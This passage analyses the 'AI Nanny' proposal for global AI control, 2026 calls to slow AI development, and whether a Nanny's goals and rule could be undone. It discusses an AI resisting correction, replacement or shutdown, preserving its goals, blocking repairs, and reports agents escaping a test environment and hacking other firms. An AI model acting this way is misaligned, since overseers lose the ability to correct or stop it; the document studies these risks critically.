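Turchin and colleagues call any global control system an "AI Nanny" if it can prevent dangerous AI and does not improve itself. They describe four levels. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a universal ban on self-improving systems. The second is a large neural network, built by an international project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would rely more on extensive knowledge than on flexible reasoning. They also suggest giving this job to an "AI king", a human mind copied into a computer and run at high speed. The third is a police force of many narrow AIs, and the fourth is Goertzel's design. They write that the fourth would be just as hard to control as any other strong AI, but that a weaker system might be intelligent enough to police research and still weak enough for people to control.

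The less intelligent versions would probably be easier to build safely, because they have less scope to reinterpret their goals or get around their limits, but they would also be worse at recognising danger. A simple surveillance network cannot judge each project on its merits, so people would have to define "self-improving" for it in advance, which has become difficult. Scientific American reported in 2026 that the AI company Anthropic says its model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's systems. Anthropic also said that AI had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, in which it builds its own successors. A network enforcing the ban would need a rule for how much AI help with coding to allow.

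The same example weakens the case for a safeguard proposed by Turchin and colleagues. They suggest building the Nanny from opaque neural networks, so that it would not understand itself well enough to improve itself easily. Claude is also a neural network, and it already does much of the programming at a company that develops its successors.

None of the four levels solves the problem of how to install a Nanny. Turchin and colleagues think that a Nanny may require a united world government, which they consider unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions. They also fear that the chance for a single international project may be passing, since many large companies already have their own projects.

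### Slowing AI without a Nanny

Goertzel's case for a Nanny starts from the premise that nobody can halt the advance of technology. On 28 July 2026, many employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary. Willison (2026) listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, who were worried about the combination of competitive pressure and AI that speeds up AI research.

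A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a developer can stop for a while when it is alarmed enough, but a company that slows down alone may lose its position to competitors. This is the dilemma in the headline, and Goertzel saw the same problem for countries.

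Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities, though he expected that progress would "still seem fast". Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
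- pacing the frontier of AI

He also wanted the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

Amodei agrees with Goertzel's premise as Goertzel worded it. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks companies and governments can slow it down, which Goertzel's premise does not rule out. If a slowdown gave people enough time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, they would not need a Nanny. The 2026 proposals are weak evidence that this would work. The signatories of the letter asked for tools that somebody still had to develop, and Amodei's five principles were an early outline for a law. He also wants a much shorter delay than the two centuries Goertzel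 allowed for.

These proposals need less surveillance than a Nanny as long as only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, because inspectors know where to find them. A complete ban might need much more. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training AI would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". A slowdown could eventually require that much surveillance too if Goertzel is right that dangerous technology will take fewer and fewer resources, because inspectors would have to watch far more people. His argument for a Nanny is therefore stronger over several decades than over the next few years.

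People also disagree about who should be in charge of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race.

In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) agreed that developers were proceeding without adequate care and that the risks were real, but he thought their sincere worry was mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. He rejected the idea that "we must get the AGI into the right hands" because he thought that good and evil dynamics run through everybody. This view counts against the unilateral route to a Nanny, which he had called conceivable in 2011. It fits better with SingularityNET, the blockchain-based AI network he helped to found. Turchin and colleagues list SingularityNET among the approaches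 that spread AI widely instead of relying on one controlling system.

Goertzel's 2026 essay also complicates his earlier assurance that power would not corrupt a Nanny. He wrote that any mind has to balance a drive to preserve itself against a drive to go beyond what it has been, and that grandiosity can take hold of companies, nations and groups of humans and AIs as well as individuals. He thought minds usually lose this balance when they struggle with others over limited resources. A Nanny with no rivals might avoid that struggle, but it would first have to get through the period of taking power.

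## Whether its mistakes and its rule could be undone

The lock-in objection is that once a Nanny had taken power, people might never be able to correct a mistaken goal or remove it from power. A machine strong enough to stop every rival AI could also stop anyone who tried to replace it, and if it resisted changes to its goals, it might resist corrections too.

Goertzel includes the objection in his own essay, among the complaints he had heard in a year or so of discussing the idea. He gives two versions without naming the people who made them. In one, the builders realise they made a mistake in the goals, and the Nanny won't let them adjust it. In the other, somebody notices a fatal flaw in the whole approach shortly after launch, when nobody can undo it. A commenter on the essay asked whether people had seen *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defence computer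 takes over the world and its makers cannot switch it off.

Sotala and Yampolskiy do not raise this objection against the Nanny, but elsewhere in the survey they worry that people could lose the ability to replace AGIs in general. They expect replacement to become "ever more difficult" as society relies more on AGIs, even if the AGIs stop being subservient. They add that even a confined AGI might gain enough influence over people to keep them from resetting it, and cite I. J. Good's warning that a superhuman machine could use social manipulation to do this. These concerns fit a Nanny well, since it would control the world's robots as well as influence people.

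### A flaw found after a year

Suppose that a year after launch, the Nanny's medical robots start treating dying patients who have refused treatment. One of its intended goals is to help abolish involuntary death, and two errors could lead to this behaviour. The builders may have written the goal as they intended, but the Nanny now classifies nearly every refusal as involuntary, because dying people are often frightened or in pain. Or the builders may have left out the word "involuntary", and the Nanny correctly interprets its goal as abolishing all death.

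If the Nanny has misread the goal, its inhibition against modifying its goals does not prevent a correction, because the wording can stay the same. The mandate to be open-minded is meant for this situation. Doctors and relatives can argue that a frightened person is still able to make a choice, and the Nanny has to take the argument seriously. But it does not have to agree, and it decides which of its critics count as intelligent and thoughtful. Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might also misinterpret this mandate, and then refuse to reconsider a wrong reading of its other mandates.

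The Nanny's open-mindedness helps much less if its builders wrote the goal wrongly. The mandate covers suggestions that the Nanny is misinterpreting its "initial, preprogrammed goals", so it could listen to every critic and correctly conclude that it has understood its instructions. A rule that its real goal is whatever its builders meant would give the Nanny a reason to change course, but Goertzel's sketch does not include one. The inhibition against modifying goals also makes the mistake harder to correct.

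The majority clause could help with either error. If a strong majority would oppose forced treatment, the Nanny should stop, whatever its reason for starting. But the clause only blocks actions and doesn't remove the goal behind them. A Nanny that still aimed to abolish all death would look for methods that most people did not oppose, or try to change their views. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that AGIs might become more capable of changing human values than people are of changing theirs. And if only 55 per cent of people objected, the Nanny might not count them as a strong majority and could carry on.

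The builders might then try to repair it from outside. The inhibition applies to the Nanny changing its own goals, so it does not clearly forbid people from changing them. However, a tool for rewriting those goals would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry them out, and so would a second AI built to replace it. The Nanny's mandate to stop dangerous projects would therefore lead it to block repairs too, unless the majority clause took precedence.

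Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal that might leave people a way to shut down an AI Nanny. Designers would make an AGI indifferent to a particular event, such as the detonation of explosives attached to its hardware, so that it had no motive to prevent the event. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider such methods worth studying but would not rely on them exclusively. The indifference that let a Nanny's builders destroy it would also let terrorists destroy it, or a government that wanted to restart a banned project. A secret override carries a similar danger, because making a Nanny easier to correct also makes it easier for the people it is supposed to restrain to disable it.

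A trial in a few hospitals before launch could well reveal the problem with forced treatment, but it would be less likely to reveal a flaw that appeared only when the Nanny controlled everything.

Some goals could also become wrong even if nobody made a mistake. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that different generations have had very different values, and they expect ours to change considerably. In 1811, two centuries before Goertzel's essay, slavery was legal in British colonies and much of the United States. A Nanny launched then, with goals that suited its builders perfectly, would have enforced them until 2011. The majority clause would have let later generations veto its actions, but not give it better goals.

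### Whether power would change it

Some of Goertzel's critics feared the opposite problem, that the Nanny would abandon its goals and become a dictator. Goertzel replied that power corrupts people but not intelligent systems in general. Whether that holds for the Nanny depends on how its builders make it. Goertzel and Pitt warned against giving a powerful AGI closely human-like motives, because people with great power and no oversight often abuse that power. Turchin and colleagues suggest an "AI king" that is a copy of a human mind, and it would have those motives.

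For a machine with explicit goals, Goertzel's answer has good support. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their design, will protect their goals from modification unless their designers explicitly counteract this tendency. A system whose goal is to prevent disease, for example, can predict that it would prevent less disease if somebody gave it a different goal, so by its present standards the change would be a loss. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine claims of this sort and finds that rational choice is biased towards preserving one's desires, even if they are selected at random. This bias does not guarantee that any particular machine will protect its goals.

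Goal stability would help keep a well-made Nanny from becoming a tyrant, but it would also make a badly made one hard to correct. Goertzel answered the fear that good goals would deteriorate, whereas the lock-in objection is mostly about goals that were wrong from the start and stay that way. Omohundro expects almost any advanced AI to tend to preserve its goals, and Goertzel's inhibition against changing them strengthens that tendency.

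Goertzel, who co-edited the proceedings in which Omohundro's paper appeared, called it "an instant classic", but he thought its claims about power and resources applied only to an AI with rough equals. He expected the Nanny to have no such equals unless it met alien minds or somebody got a comparable AI past its defences.

Goertzel was partly right. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the argument, agents that violate certain axioms of rational behaviour have weaknesses that other agents can exploit, and these weaknesses matter less for a machine with no serious opponents. Bostrom (2012) similarly says in *The Superintelligent Will* that a "singleton", a single agency in control of the world, would not need new technology to keep up in an arms race.

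Bostrom agrees with the survey, though, that an agent can have reasons to acquire resources even without rivals. In one of his examples, an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check its count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by acquiring more resources, it will keep acquiring them. Similarly, a Nanny with a mandate to abolish disease could always look for one more hidden infection.

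Bostrom also notes that humans might threaten such an agent, and that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid useful technologies that would make rebellion easier. People under a flawed Nanny might need those technologies to correct it.

Goertzel could have given a better answer by using Omohundro's own definition, under which the tendencies appear only if designers do not counteract them. The proposal tries to counteract them by limiting the Nanny's self-improvement and, in Goertzel and Pitt's version, by giving it no inclination to reproduce. The mandate to hand over power is another such attempt, and the promise that the Nanny will be temporary depends on it.

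### The handover

Goertzel said he had chosen the 200-year limit on the Nanny's rule somewhat arbitrarily, for convenience. Control would then pass to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. The mandate does not require that AI to be friendly, though Goertzel hoped people would know by then how to make it so. When people asked what would happen afterwards, he replied that he had no idea and that this was "the whole point", since two centuries of protected research would teach people much more about what was possible.

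Stable goals would help, because a Nanny that kept its goals would also keep the goal of giving up power. But it would also have to let somebody build an AI more intelligent than itself, after preventing that for up to two centuries. It would then face a machine at least as capable as itself, so Omohundro's argument would apply again, even on Goertzel's narrow reading of it, just when the Nanny was supposed to give up power.

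The Nanny might also build its successor itself. If it wanted its goals to survive, it could cede control on time but give the successor the same goals, mistakes included, and people would have to live with those mistakes after the Nanny's rule ended. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and a successor that shared the Nanny's goals would probably leave less to chance, for the Nanny, than one designed by people.

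Some critics asked Goertzel what would happen if people learned to build a friendly superintelligence after only 20 years. He agreed that they would have to wait another 180, but he didn't think this mattered much, because if the Nanny was working well, people would be alive and having "a pretty good time". His own wording, "within 200 years", already allows a handover in year 20. The builders would only have to make this clear, and they would have good reason to, because people would otherwise spend 180 unnecessary years exposed to any flaw in the Nanny.

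Goertzel and Pitt's Nanny releases control not on a fixed date but once there is sufficient understanding of AGI architecture and ethics. This avoids both a pointless wait and the danger of handing over to an unsafe AI because time has run out. But somebody has to judge when understanding is sufficient. If the Nanny decides, it may, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, always require another test. People could decide instead, but they would need a way to make the Nanny accept their decision.

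With a fixed date, the 200 years might pass before anyone had solved the problem. Goertzel suggested relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. Unless the builders had planned for this from the start, the Nanny would have to change the mandate it most needed to keep. A strong majority might well oppose handing the world to an unsafe AI, but the majority clause would then conflict with the mandate.

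Renewals could also go on for a very long time. If each 200-year term had an even chance of producing a solution, the Nanny would rule for 400 years on average, with a one in eight chance that the problem was still unsolved after 600. That would amount to the very long constraint that Goertzel called undesirable. The permanent Nanny that *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* allows for need not differ much in design from the temporary one. Without the handover mandate, the essay's Nanny would have no instruction to give up power, so a mistake in that one goal could make a temporary Nanny permanent.

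### Whether the alternatives are worse

Goertzel's only reply to the objection that people might notice a fatal flaw too late was "Oops." He did not suggest that anyone could reverse the mistake, which leaves only his general test of whether the alternatives are worse.

It is reasonable to compare an AI Nanny with its alternatives, but the comparison has to account for how easily people can abandon each one. If a law or treaty to slow AI works badly, they can repeal it and try something else, including a Nanny. After installing a Nanny, they may have no further choice. So even if a Nanny looks slightly better than a slowdown today, it could make sense to try the slowdown first, provided the danger in the meantime is small. If Goertzel is right that small groups will soon be able to cause enormous destruction, waiting could be the worse mistake, because extinction is also irreversible.

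A locked-in mistake also need not be the total loss assumed in the rough inequality. Two centuries of forced medical treatment would be cruel, but humanity would survive. Someone who expected extinction without a Nanny could reasonably accept that risk. Accepting it would be much harder to justify if a treaty had a good chance of preventing extinction.

Goertzel and Pitt's community of AGIs might be easier to correct than a single Nanny, but if several Nannies shared the same badly written goal, none would see the others' pursuit of it as a mistake. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that AGIs that cooperated well with each other might still exploit humans, who would be too weak to give them a reason not to.
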